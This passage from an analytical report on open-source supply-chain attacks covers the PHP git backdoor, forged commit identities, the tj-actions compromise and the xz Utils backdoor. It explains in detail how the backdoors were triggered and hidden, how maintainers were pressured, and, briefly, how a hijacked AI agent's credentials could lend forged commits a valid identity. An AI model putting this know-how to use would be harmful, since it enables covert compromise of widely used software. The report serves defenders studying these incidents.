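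One of the 39 is the harmless error message from "Acosta", so 38 faulty commits were still in the kernel. Adding the 25 repaired ones and the one its author withdrew makes 64, or about 15% of the total. Maintainers had accepted all 64. The Board didn't say how many of these mistakes affected security, and the university's patches may not be typical, since the group often worked in obscure error-handling code. But Wu and Lu tried to hide their bugs in the same sort of code, and the number of patches is far larger than in the live trial.

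The second reading also shows that review depends on how much attention people can give it. Kernel developers could see many of the mistakes once they had a reason to look. Ordinarily, a maintainer reviewing a five-line fix has hundreds of other messages waiting and no reason to think the fix deserves an hour. When Wu and Lu reported their findings before submitting the paper, the developers told them that review was largely manual and could go wrong. They also said that they tried to treat everyone equally and would not assume that a contributor might be malicious.

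An experienced attacker would need little time or money to try this. The two false names required only free email accounts, and Wu and Lu write that one researcher did all the work on the three patches, including the manual analysis, within a week. That researcher belonged to a group with years of experience in kernel bugs, so a newcomer would need much longer. Bugs whose fixes could serve as cover stories were easy to find. Kernel developers had fixed 1,228 memory leaks and 353 reference-count leaks in the previous two years, and running Syzkaller for a week on an ordinary desktop computer found 12 more.

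Producing a flaw that an attacker could use would be harder than getting a bug past reviewers. Wu and Lu acknowledge that their planted bugs might not have been exploitable, and at least one of them wasn't a bug. A real attacker would need a mistake that reviewers miss, that the attacker can trigger on other people's machines, and that survives testing until it reaches a release. The trial tested only whether reviewers would miss the mistake. People wrote and reviewed the patches, so the trial can't show how reviewers would treat code from an AI agent.

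Wu and Lu point out that an attacker whose patch fails can send another. A refusal did them little harm, since maintainers took "Acosta" for a beginner and offered advice. But repeated attempts leave a public record. Once people had a reason to search the mailing list in April 2021, they identified the study's email threads within a day, even though the paper disguised the code and left out the names.

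## How did forged commits get into PHP's repository in 2021?

On 28 March 2021, somebody added a backdoor to the source code of PHP, which many websites run on. Wu and Lu had needed a maintainer to accept their patches, but this attacker could commit directly to the project's git server. The commit was under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP. Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, removed the code that morning. In the evening, a second commit put it back under Popov's name.

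### A backdoor labelled as a typo

PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reproduces the first commit. Its message was "[skip-ci] Fix typo". The tag in brackets is used to skip automated tests, which is common for corrections that can't break anything. The commit listed Lerdorf as author and committer and ended with "Signed-off-by: Rasmus Lerdorf", an official-looking line that anyone can type.

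The supposed typo fix added eleven lines to the part of PHP that compresses web pages before sending them. When a browser requests a page, it sends short pieces of information called headers, including one named User-Agent that describes the browser. The new code looked for a header named User-Agentt, with an extra t, which ordinary browsers don't send. If that header began with the word "zerodium", PHP ran the rest of it as code. Anyone who knew this could have taken control of a website running the altered version with a single request and no password. Sophos' *PHP web language narrowly avoids dangerous supply chain attack* notes that the attacker could run any command and adapt the attack along the way.

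The added code contained the words "REMOVETHIS: sold to zerodium, mid 2017". Zerodium was a company that bought undisclosed security flaws, and the attacker probably wanted to implicate it, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, guessed that researchers had failed to sell the exploit and "burned it for fun", as quoted in The Stack. Neither explanation comes with evidence. But an attacker who wanted to keep using the backdoor would have had no reason to label it conspicuously, or to restore it once PHP's developers knew about it, so the attack may have been a stunt.

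### How the attacker got in

Popov first assumed that someone had broken into Lerdorf's account, so he revoked its access. When the second commit appeared under his own name, he checked the logs of gitolite, the software that controlled who could push (upload) commits to the server. The two malicious commits had no entries, though every neighbouring commit did. In his first announcement, Popov (2021) wrote that "everything points towards" a break-in to the server itself, which would have let the attacker bypass gitolite's access controls.

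Popov withdrew it eight days later, in an update to PHP's mailing list on 6 April. He explained that the server accepted commits by a second route, which he had not known about. Developers normally pushed over SSH, a secure connection that identified each of them by a cryptographic key, and gitolite recorded the push. The server also let them push over HTTPS, the protocol that websites use, with only a username and password. Gitolite did not handle HTTPS pushes, so it had no record of them, but the web server's logs contained both malicious pushes.

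According to those logs, the attacker twice tried to log in with an email address beginning "rasmus@", and succeeded about an hour and a half later as "rasmus". For the second commit, the attacker tried "nikita.ppv", "nikitappv" and "nikita" before trying the correct username, "nikic". That also failed twice, then worked two minutes later. The search for Popov's username took just over four minutes. The attacker evidently had working passwords for both men and was unsure only of their usernames.

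Popov tentatively suggested that the user database had leaked from master.php.net, the server that checked passwords. The server ran very old software and stored each password as "essentially a plain md5 hash", a scrambled form that lets a thief test guesses very quickly. But he had no specific evidence of a leak, and he noted that someone with the database shouldn't have needed to guess usernames. Passwords stolen from another website might better explain the guessing, since the first usernames tried for both men seem to come from their email addresses. But both men would have to have reused a password, and there is no evidence that they did. Nobody has established who the attacker was or how they got the passwords.

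Popov also wrote that revoking Lerdorf's access hadn't really made sense, because anyone with write access could have put Lerdorf's name on a commit. But the attacker had used Lerdorf's account, and the revocation may be why the second push came through another account.

### Seven hours in the repository

The first commit arrived at 05:58 Central European time on a Sunday. Some PHP developers read new commits after they enter the repository, and one of them, Michael Voříšek, asked what the strange line was for. Another, Jake Birchall, replied that it ran code from the web request. Popov reverted the commit at 11:16, a little over five hours after it arrived, according to the timestamps in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021).

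The second commit arrived at 18:13. Packet Storm's *Hackers Backdoor PHP After Breaching Internal Git Server* credits Voříšek with spotting this commit too. Another maintainer, Levi Morrison, reverted it 1 hour and 40 minutes after the push. The backdoor was in the main source code for about seven hours in total.

This was a quick response for a weekend, but the backdoor was easy to spot. The commit was presented as a typo fix, yet it added eleven lines of code that executed text from a stranger's web request. Wu and Lu tried to hide each of their bugs in a few lines that looked like good practice. A similar bug committed under Lerdorf's name might have lasted much longer, and PHP's fast response to a crude backdoor is weak evidence of how its developers would have handled a subtle one.

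No release contained the backdoor. Both commits went to the development branch for PHP 8.1, which was due at the end of the year, and Wordfence's *PHP Compromised* quotes Popov's assurance that the changes never reached any "tags or release artifacts". Only someone who built PHP from the unfinished code during those seven hours could have run the backdoor. Even if nobody had noticed it that Sunday, most users would not have received it for about eight months, and any developer could have found it in that time.

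The maintainers couldn't be sure that these were the only two malicious changes. They postponed the next updates to PHP 7.4 and 8.0 by two weeks to search the rest of the code. Several people used their own copies of the repository to confirm that the attacker hadn't rewritten its history, but PHP.Watch warned that this did not rule out other backdoors.

### What PHP changed

PHP moved its main repository to GitHub, which had previously held only a copy, and stopped using karma, its own system for granting write access. Developers now needed to belong to PHP's GitHub organisation, which required two-factor login. Popov later explained that building a safe new server would first have required finding out how the attacker got in, and most of the code was already on GitHub.

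The maintainers made this decision while they still believed someone had broken into the server. It also blocked the route the attacker had actually used, because a stolen password alone would no longer be enough to push code. In April they reset every php.net password, started storing passwords more securely, and moved the user database to a new system.

PHP's developers also discussed stricter rules, including a requirement that every commit carry a cryptographic signature. Lerdorf thought this was feasible for the main source code. A contributor who had worked on PHP's website wanted signatures there too. He recalled that in his time, a push to the website's main branch went live automatically, so a malicious commit would have reached visitors without waiting for a release.

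Max Semenik made the other proposal, which was to ban direct pushes so that every change would need a pull request. George Banyard thought this excessive for a simple typo fix, although the attacker had passed off the malicious code as one. Others had practical objections, because PHP maintains several versions at once and copying a fix from one to the next often causes conflicts that somebody has to resolve by hand. Three years later the developers were again debating whether to require signatures, and one of them had assumed they were already required.

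### What the names and signatures on a commit prove

Git distinguishes the author, who wrote a change, from the committer, who recorded it in the repository. They are often different people. For example, when a kernel maintainer accepts an emailed patch, the maintainer becomes the committer and the person who wrote the patch remains the author. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) adds a third role, the pusher, who uploads the commit to the server.

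| Information | Where it comes from | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer names | Text that the person making the commit can choose | Nothing by itself |
| Pusher | The account that logs in to the server | Someone had that account's password, key or other credential |
| Signature | A private key on the committer's side | Someone with that key made this exact commit |

The committer name is as easy to change as the author name, and it can even change by accident. Corbet (2025) reports that in June 2025 Linus Torvalds received kernel changes, some of which falsely named him as the committer. Administrators temporarily blocked the sender, Kees Cook, from his kernel.org account, but Cook had altered the commits unintentionally while using git.

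GitHub's page for a commit shows the author and committer but not the pusher. In PHP's case the pusher's login was also misleading, because the attacker had real passwords. Requiring signatures would have stopped both commits unless the attacker had also stolen a signing key.

A committer signs a commit with a private key, which produces a signature that depends on the commit's contents, the names recorded in it and its place in the project's history. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if any of those details change. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the author name is correct, since the committer can sign a commit that credits someone else. It also doesn't prove that the code is safe or that the key's owner approved it. A hijacked agent's commits can carry a valid identity because the agent works with credentials its user gave it.

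When someone makes a commit through GitHub's website, GitHub signs it with its own key. That signature proves someone used a logged-in account, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the developer holds. Holtgrave and colleagues want GitHub to display the two kinds of signature differently.

A missing signature is suspicious only if the person normally signs everything, and very few people do. Holtgrave and colleagues examined 50,328 GitHub projects that many other packages depend on. In these projects, 95.4% of committers had never signed a commit, and only 2.0% had signed all of theirs. The study counted email addresses, so someone with several addresses was counted more than once. In 72.1% of the projects, nobody had ever signed a commit. These figures cover many years of old commits. By 2023 about half of new commits were signed, but that seems to include signatures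 that GitHub adds automatically.

The study's abstract also states that attackers could abuse the contribution workflows of 85.9% of the projects. That percentage comes from the 7,546 projects for which the researchers could see who had pushed commits between April and July 2024. In 6,479 of them, at least one commit was pushed by an account that was not also its author and committer. This often happens for innocent reasons, such as maintainers merging other people's work or bots copying code from another site. The figure is an upper limit on how many projects could overlook a false name because mismatched names are normal there, and it doesn't mean that an outsider could break into them.

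False names can also help an attacker build a reputation. GitHub lets users add an email address to their account without proving that they own it, then credits them with any old commits under that address if nobody else has claimed it. An attacker could use this to look like an experienced contributor to a well-known project without writing any code. Holtgrave and colleagues found about 3 million commits with no linked account. They report 573,043 claimable addresses, but the paper elsewhere gives the same number as the total number of valid addresses, so the true figure is probably lower. None of the 55 pieces of online security advice they read mentioned this trick.

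### Two other attacks under false names

In November 2003 someone tried to plant a backdoor in a copy of the Linux kernel's source code. The kernel's developers used a system called BitKeeper, and the company behind it maintained a second copy in an older system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. The attacker broke into the server with the CVS copy and added two lines under the username of David Miller, a real kernel developer. The lines looked like a check on whether the current user was root, the account with full control of the machine. But the attacker had written `current->uid = 0`, with one equals sign instead of two, which makes the user root. Extra brackets around it prevented the usual compiler warning. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, explained that his company compared the two copies every night and found the change within a day. McVoy missed the single equals sign until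 other developers pointed it out, so he might not have noticed anything wrong if he had only read the code. Torvalds said the backdoor couldn't have reached an official release, because nobody merged code from the CVS copy. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), nobody identified the attacker.

In March 2025 an attacker used a bot's name to compromise tj-actions/changed-files, a CI component that lists the files in a change. The malicious commit named Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, as its author. The attacker then redirected the component's version tags, which projects use to request a particular version, to that commit. NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail* lists every version from 1 to 45.0.7 as affected, so even projects that had chosen an old version ran the new code, which exposed passwords and keys in their CI logs. More than 23,000 projects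 used the component, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066*. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack with a tool that monitors CI jobs as they run. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that the attacker had added the commit to one of the bot's genuine pull requests, which then merged automatically. Renovate's maintainer, writing partly from memory in the discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, said instead that the commit was on no branch and that the false name only made it less noticeable. Either way, the attacker needed write access to move the tags, and CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) names an earlier compromise of another CI component as the possible source. The real bot signs its commits, so GitHub marked the forged one "Unverified", but Renovate's maintainer doubted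 that most people look at that label.

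## How did the xz attacker earn commit rights and hide a backdoor?

Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz Utils, gave the attacker, a contributor called Jia Tan, permission to change the code and publish it, so the attacker did not need a stolen password or a forged name. In early 2024 Jia Tan used that permission to release two versions containing a backdoor, which would have let the holder of a secret key take over servers without logging in.

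xz Utils compresses files, and Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. Few people run it deliberately. Linux distributions (Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and other collections of software that people install as a complete operating system) use it to pack and unpack their own components. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number of Debian and Ubuntu packages that used it at nearly 30,000.

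### Patches, then complaints

Most of the dates come from Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small file that sets how text editors format the code. Jia Tan sent a fix for a build problem a month later and then more patches, all harmless as far as anyone can tell. Collin merged the first of them in early 2022.

In November 2021 the same account made a change that looks more suspicious. It replaced a safe text-printing function in libarchive, another compression library, with a less safe one, and libarchive's maintainers accepted it. It is uncertain whether this change was related to the attack on xz, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024).

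On 22 April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been merged. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," he wrote, but Jia Tan had sent this one only three days earlier, and Collin had already merged four others. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role.

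Kumar wrote again in June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Kumar then accused him of choking the project. Ens said that he was sorry about Collin's health but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over either the C version or the Java version. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

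Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, false accounts that make one party look like several independent people. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. But *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined the project's messages and accounts and found no direct link between Jia Tan and either Kumar or Ens.

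It is unclear how much the pressure mattered. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan in May, when Kumar had complained only once, and he told the list that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer. The complaints may have hurried a decision that Jia Tan's work had already made likely. They also took less effort than the rest of the operation, since Cox lists only seven emails from the two accounts over two months.

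### From helper to publisher

By September 2022 Jia Tan was announcing plans for the next major release. In October the account joined the project's organisation on GitHub, and in November Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with one that reached both of them. The first clear evidence that Jia Tan had write access is a batch of commits merged directly into the repository on 30 December, 14 months after the first patch. The event-stream attacker had gained both write access and publishing rights by sending one email.

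Jia Tan next gained permission to publish releases. In his review of the project's history on Tukaani, the project's website, Collin writes that Jia Tan signed the git tag for version 5.4.2, released in March 2023, but that Collin himself made the file people downloaded. This corrects Cox, who names 5.4.2 as the first release that Jia Tan built. Jia Tan made the files for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin later checked these five releases and found nothing malicious.

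Jia Tan did a great deal of real work, submitting more than 500 patches across several projects according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Przymus and Durieux found that most of the lines Jia Tan changed in xz were documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny and take less effort than code. They suspect that software did much of the translating, because one person was unlikely to know so many languages.

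Jia Tan also did serious programming, including a faster version of the decompression code, which Collin had requested and still considers good. Other commits contained ordinary mistakes, such as a memory leak in a test. The two also disagreed, as colleagues do. Collin thought some of Jia Tan's additions were useless and accepted them only because Jia Tan kept insisting.

Before the official release of version 5.4.5, Collin noticed that its packaged files had the wrong ownership and permission settings. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had run `make dist` instead of the project's own command, `make mydist`, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit to that. Collin compared the package with one he had built himself, found no other differences, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison would have revealed the altered build script in 5.6.0, though he might have mistaken the script for a newer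 version of a standard file.

### Checks disarmed in advance

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes important open-source programs. In March 2023 Jia Tan asked to replace Collin as xz's main contact for the service. Collin approved the change because Jia Tan was a maintainer by then.

In June a newcomer called Hans Jansen sent patches that added indirect functions, or ifuncs, to xz. Ifuncs let a library contain several versions of a function. When a program starts, a small piece of code called a resolver picks the version that suits the processor. The patches made xz slightly faster, but they also added a way to run code very early in any program that loads the library, which the backdoor later needed. Collin reworked the patches, and Jia Tan merged the result.

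Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen's patches were a genuine improvement. But Jansen has no other presence on the internet, and the account returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the infected version. That is hard to explain if Jansen was an unconnected volunteer.

On 7 July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off ifuncs when testing xz, because they were incompatible with a tool for detecting memory errors. Lins and colleagues report that a bot labels a request "ready to merge" if the person making it has contributed to the project and is one of its listed contacts. Jia Tan met both conditions, and Google's staff quickly approved the request. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

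The request may have achieved less than its reputation suggests. The backdoor went only into Debian and RPM packages (RPM is the format Fedora and Red Hat use), so the copy OSS-Fuzz tested would not have contained it. At most, fuzzing might have exposed faults in the ifunc code and led someone to examine that part of the library.

Jia Tan also sabotaged the build process's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict what it can access. These restrictions limit the damage an attacker can do after taking over the program. The build process checks whether a computer supports Landlock by trying to compile a tiny test program. In late February 2024, Jia Tan added a stray dot at the start of a line in that program, which stopped it from ever compiling, so the build process always reported Landlock as missing.

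The purpose of the dot is unclear. Landlock protects the `xz` command and not the library that carried the backdoor, so Cox thinks the dot was preparation for something else. Collin's review shows that the dot was in the instructions for CMake, an alternative build tool, and not in xz's usual build script, where Cox places it. It therefore affected only people who built xz with CMake. Git records Collin as the committer of the change, and he found no sign that anyone had forged his name on commits, so he probably just missed the dot.

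After the attack, people searched Jia Tan's other commits for more sabotage and sometimes saw it where there was none. One commit shortened the instructions for reporting security problems, which looked like an attempt to discourage reports. Collin had already asked for simpler templates elsewhere in the project and thought this change was reasonable.

### A backdoor assembled from test files

The backdoor was a file of compiled machine code. Such a file would have raised questions in the repository, so the attacker disguised it as test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual compressed files for testing, and xz already had a folder of them. According to the folder's description, many had been made by hand and had no source code. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several more, two of which contained the backdoor in scrambled form.

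Freund (2024) remarked in his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that no test in version 5.6.0 used these files. Collin corrects this in his review, explaining that xz's test script automatically tries to decompress everything in the folder, so the new files did behave like ordinary tests.

The files did nothing harmful on their own. The code that extracted the backdoor was in a build script, `build-to-host.m4`. When Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February, the release artefact included this script but the repository did not. Projects that use the same build system as xz routinely add scripts of this kind when they package a release, so an extra one was not suspicious. The attacker had raised the script's version number from 3 to 30 and updated the copyright year. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes the altered lines as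 "fairly plausible" to anyone who checked.

When a distribution built its xz package from the release, this happened:

1. The altered script searched the source folders for a file containing a particular pattern of characters and found the first test file, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`.
2. It swapped a few characters back to their original values. This repaired the "corrupt" part of the file, which decompressed into a second script.
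3. The second script opened the other test file, `good-large_compressed.lzma`. It repeatedly threw away one kilobyte and kept the next two, unscrambled part of what remained with a simple substitution cipher, and decompressed it into a third script.
4. The third script checked where it was running. It continued only on 64-bit Linux with an Intel-type processor, with the GNU compiler and linker, and during the build of a Debian or RPM package.
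5. If everything matched, it edited the build instructions so that they added the hidden machine code to liblzma, xz's library.

A developer who downloaded the same release and built it normally got a clean library because of the check in the fourth step. Freund thinks the attacker added that check to frustrate investigators.

Checking the signature on the release would not have helped, since Jia Tan really was a maintainer and the signature was valid.

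### How an SSH server came to load a compression library

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers over a network. Its server program, sshd, waits for connections and checks passwords and keys. Because sshd usually runs with full control of the machine, it is one of the most valuable programs for an attacker to compromise.

OpenSSH doesn't use xz. But on many Linux systems, a program called systemd starts the other services. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd, the OpenSSH server, to notify systemd when it is ready. The function that does this is in a library called libsystemd, which at the time also loaded xz's library, liblzma. Loading libsystemd therefore put the attacker's code in the same process as the code that checks logins. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't modify sshd in this way, so sshd didn't load liblzma through libsystemd on those systems.

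When sshd starts, the system fills in a table with the memory address of each library function that sshd will call, then makes the table read-only to prevent tampering. Ifunc resolvers run while the table can still be changed. The backdoor took over two of xz's resolvers and used them to monitor the table as it was filled. When the entry for `RSA_public_decrypt` came up, the backdoor substituted the address of its own function.

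sshd calls that function to check a login made with an RSA key, a common type of cryptographic key. Such a key contains a very large number that the person connecting can choose freely, so the attacker could hide a command in it. If the backdoor found a command that matched the attacker's private key, it ran the command with full control of the machine before the login had finished. For everyone else, it passed the request to the real function and the login went ahead as usual. According to Przymus and Durieux, the holder of the key could also log in with any password.

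Only the holder of the private key could use the xz backdoor, even after its workings became public, so the attacker evidently wanted to keep the access to themselves. The PHP backdoor, by contrast, required only a misspelled header and the right word, so anyone who read the source could have used it.

### The push into Linux distributions

Most users get a new version of xz only after their distribution adopts it. Debian added 5.6.0 two days after its release to its unstable version, which receives new software first. On 27 February Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Fedora developer, to get 5.6.0 into the upcoming Fedora 40.

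On 29 February, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have stopped the backdoor from reaching sshd in later versions. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that news of this made the attacker hurry. Developers had mentioned the idea publicly in late January, but Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January, so the final stage was probably already under way by then.

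The second threat was a bug in the backdoor. On 4 March people using Red Hat's distributions began seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and the errors pointed to the function where the backdoor started. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix that was unrelated to the cause. The next day Jia Tan fixed the bug by replacing the two test files, and published version 5.6.1. The reason given in the commit message was that the original files contained random data from Jia Tan's own computer and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

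The new version's hidden script also looked for additional code in any test file that contained certain markers. The attacker could therefore have updated the backdoor later by adding a new test file, without needing another such excuse.

On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to move to 5.6.1. Several other accounts with no history supported the request, as Kumar and Ens had supported Jia Tan two years before, and Debian updated two days later. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker also timed the release for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which came out at the end of April. However, the requests Cox found all concerned Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu.

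Jia Tan's influence was still growing when the attack came to light. On 20 March, Collin had proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox found no indication that Collin meant any harm, but the listing would have put the attacker in a good position to send patches to the kernel.

By then the backdoor was in the testing and unstable versions of Debian, in the Fedora 40 beta and in Rawhide, Fedora's development version. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) adds openSUSE. Linux Compatible also lists advisories from Kali, Arch and Gentoo. Arch and Gentoo had distributed the compromised release, but their sshd never loaded the library. The Linux versions that most companies run on their servers did not contain the backdoor.

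### A login that took half a second too long

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, noticed over several weeks that SSH logins on an unstable version of Debian were using a surprising amount of processor time. He had also seen Valgrind errors involving liblzma. He timed a login attempt for a nonexistent user, which took 0.3 seconds with the old version of liblzma and 0.8 seconds with the new one.

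Every time sshd started a new process, the backdoor searched the program's memory for the functions it needed, which caused the delay. Freund at first couldn't reproduce the delay by starting sshd himself, because the backdoor stayed inactive if it found a setting called TERM, which a terminal window normally defines, or if it detected certain debugging tools. Once he had worked out these conditions, he recorded the individual processor instructions in a slow run and a fast one and looked for where they diverged.

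Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package. When he found that the problem was in the original release, he told Debian and a private mailing list for distributions' security teams on 28 March 2024, and published his findings the next day. Debian immediately went back to an older version. The first infected release had been available for 33 days.

Przymus and Durieux call the discovery lucky, and much of it was, since few people would investigate a half-second delay on a test machine. But people were already publicly reporting errors the backdoor caused, and each new distribution that included it would have added more people who might look into them. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining Collin's trust, then released code with bugs that users noticed within ten days. If nobody had traced the cause for another month, however, the backdoor would probably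 have been in the final release of Fedora 40.

### Who was Jia Tan?

The operator of the Jia Tan account has never been identified and may never be, according to *Half a Second*, a book about the attack (Mastronardi, 2026). Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but thought it unlikely because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

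Most guesses about where the attacker lived rest on the times recorded in git. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits in the time zone of China and several other Asian countries, and 14 in zones two or three hours ahead of Universal Time, which include eastern Europe. Some people took the 14 as slips that revealed the attacker's real location.

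There are more ordinary explanations. After Bachmeyer (2024) replied to Colomar with a script for checking the timestamps, Colomar found that the recent commits with a two-hour offset seemed to be Collin's work. Jia Tan had apparently moved them to another place in the history and kept their original times. Collin lives in Finland, which is in that time zone. He adds that one of the commits people found suspicious was under his name because he had written much of it.

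Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) looked at the time of day of Jia Tan's commits. They tend to begin at noon Universal Time, which is eight in the morning on the east coast of the United States in summer, but they don't shift when American clocks change. A few important commits fall at unusual times, including those for the two infected version numbers, so a second person may have used the account. Hackaday also points out that anyone can change the time on a commit before uploading it. A careful attacker would have known that investigators would check the times, and could have faked them.

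The way the attacker worked is better evidence of who they were than the commit times. They worked for more than two years without obvious pay, understood compression, build systems and Linux internals, and built a backdoor that only they could use. That suggests a well-funded group, and many observers suspect an intelligence service. But a skilled individual could have written the patches in that time, and no public evidence points to a particular country or employer.

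### After the disclosure

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin (username Larhzu) wrote in his statement *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan had only had access to what was on GitHub. That included the new project website, which Jia Tan had moved there in January, but not Collin's own server, which held a separate copy of the code.

Distributions also worried that the attacker might have altered other software on any package-building computer that had run the infected library. Debian stopped building packages and reinstalled its build machines. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, delayed the beta of its next version because it couldn't rule out in time that the backdoor had affected other packages, according to the Wikipedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*.

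Collin spent two months reviewing Jia Tan's commits. On 29 May 2024 he published his review and a clean version, 5.6.2. Eight commits were malicious. He left them in the project's history because the test files are harmless without the build script, but he removed ifunc support. A long-standing contributor has since become the project's second maintainer. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

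Copies of the backdoor are still in circulation. Developers often run software in containers, packaged environments that include parts of an operating system, and they usually start from a ready-made image on a public site such as Docker Hub. In August 2025 Binarly reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, built in March 2024, still contained the backdoor. Other people had built images on top of these, which brought the total to more than 35. Binarly had checked only Debian-based images, in a small part of the site's nearly 12 million repositories.

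Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images. They declined, saying that people should use current images, and kept the old ones as historical artefacts. The danger is small, because an attacker would need the private key, a network connection to the container and an SSH server running inside it, and most containers don't run one. But four of the images that other people had built were the newest under their image names, so someone who downloaded the latest version in August 2025 would have received the backdoor 16 months after its discovery.

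## Which barriers cost these attackers most, and how were they caught?

The table compares how long each attack took, which barriers the attacker faced and how the attack came to light.

| | event-stream (2018) | Hypocrite commits (2020) | PHP (2021) | xz (2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the harmful change | Two months from the first preparatory package, about one from the email | About a week's work on three patches | An hour and a half of login attempts; time spent getting the passwords unknown | Almost 28 months |
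| How the attacker got access | Asked the maintainer | Needed none; emailed patches under false names | Used two maintainers' passwords | Earned it from the maintainer through 14 months of contributions |
| Disguise | A dependency that was harmless at first, then encrypted code posing as test data | Small bug fixes | A "typo" fix under a trusted name | Test files and an ordinary-looking build script |
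| Review before the change went in | None | Yes; maintainers refused all three flawed patches | None | None |
| Where the harmful code was | In an npm package, but not on GitHub | In emails | In the main repository | Partly in the repository, partly only in the release |
| Who noticed | Developers puzzled by a warning | Maintainers reading the patches | Developers reading new commits | An engineer investigating slow logins |
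| How long it was live | 52 days | Never | Seven hours in the repository, never in a release | 33 days |

### What the time went on

The xz attacker took far longer than the others, but spent only half of the 28 months getting write access. Going by the dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan could merge changes directly by the end of December 2022 and added the backdoor almost 14 months later. An attacker who only wanted harmful code in the repository could have put it there at the start of 2023. Jia Tan used the extra year to start making the release files and to get the ifunc code into the library, both of which the backdoor needed. The delay also gave Collin another year to get used to Jia Tan's role.

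These dates probably overstate the effort. Jia Tan's 500 or so patches average about 18 a month across several projects, which could have been part-time work.

The event-stream attacker got the same kind of lasting control by sending one email. Tarr no longer wanted his package, while Collin still cared about his, and their communities also had different customs. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* traces Tarr's habit of sharing access to a popular 2013 blog post in which the developer Felix Geisendörfer advised maintainers to give commit access to anyone who sent them a pull request. Debian, at the other extreme, requires people who want commit access to read a manual, find a mentor and meet a maintainer who can vouch for their identity. Someone like Jia Tan could probably manage the first two steps, but would have to appear in person for the third.

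The PHP attacker got in quickly, but the stolen passwords were useless once PHP had moved to GitHub. Maintainers had given right9ctrl and Jia Tan their access, so both kept it until somebody found the harmful code.

Disguising the code took skill more than time, and the attackers who wanted to stay hidden put much more effort into it. The event-stream code ran only inside one company's wallet and the xz backdoor could be used only with one key, whereas the PHP attacker just wrote a misleading commit message. Hijacking an agent with write access could most obviously save an attacker the wait for permission, but it would not by itself keep a backdoor from being noticed.

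### Who reviewed the harmful code

Only the kernel maintainers reviewed the flawed code before it was merged, and they rejected it. The other three attackers didn't have to get past a reviewer, because PHP let anyone with an account commit directly, and right9ctrl and Jia Tan had become the people who approved changes. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) describes the backdoored version of xz as "self-merged".

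Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) asked 17 security experts to rate 33 safeguards for *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*. Reviewing pull requests nonetheless got the highest average score for usefulness, 4.6 out of 5. The four cases neither confirm nor contradict that rating, since three of the attackers never faced a review and the kernel trial was tiny.

The same experts considered protection rules for a project's main branch useful and cheap. Requiring a second person's approval would have been an obstacle in PHP, where other developers were available to give it. It would have done little to protect event-stream, because right9ctrl was an administrator of the repository and the only active maintainer.

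### How people noticed

No automated security check caught any of the three real attacks. PHP's developers caught the PHP attack because some of them habitually read new commits. Users caught the other two by investigating side effects of the hidden code, namely the decryption warning in event-stream and the slow logins in xz.

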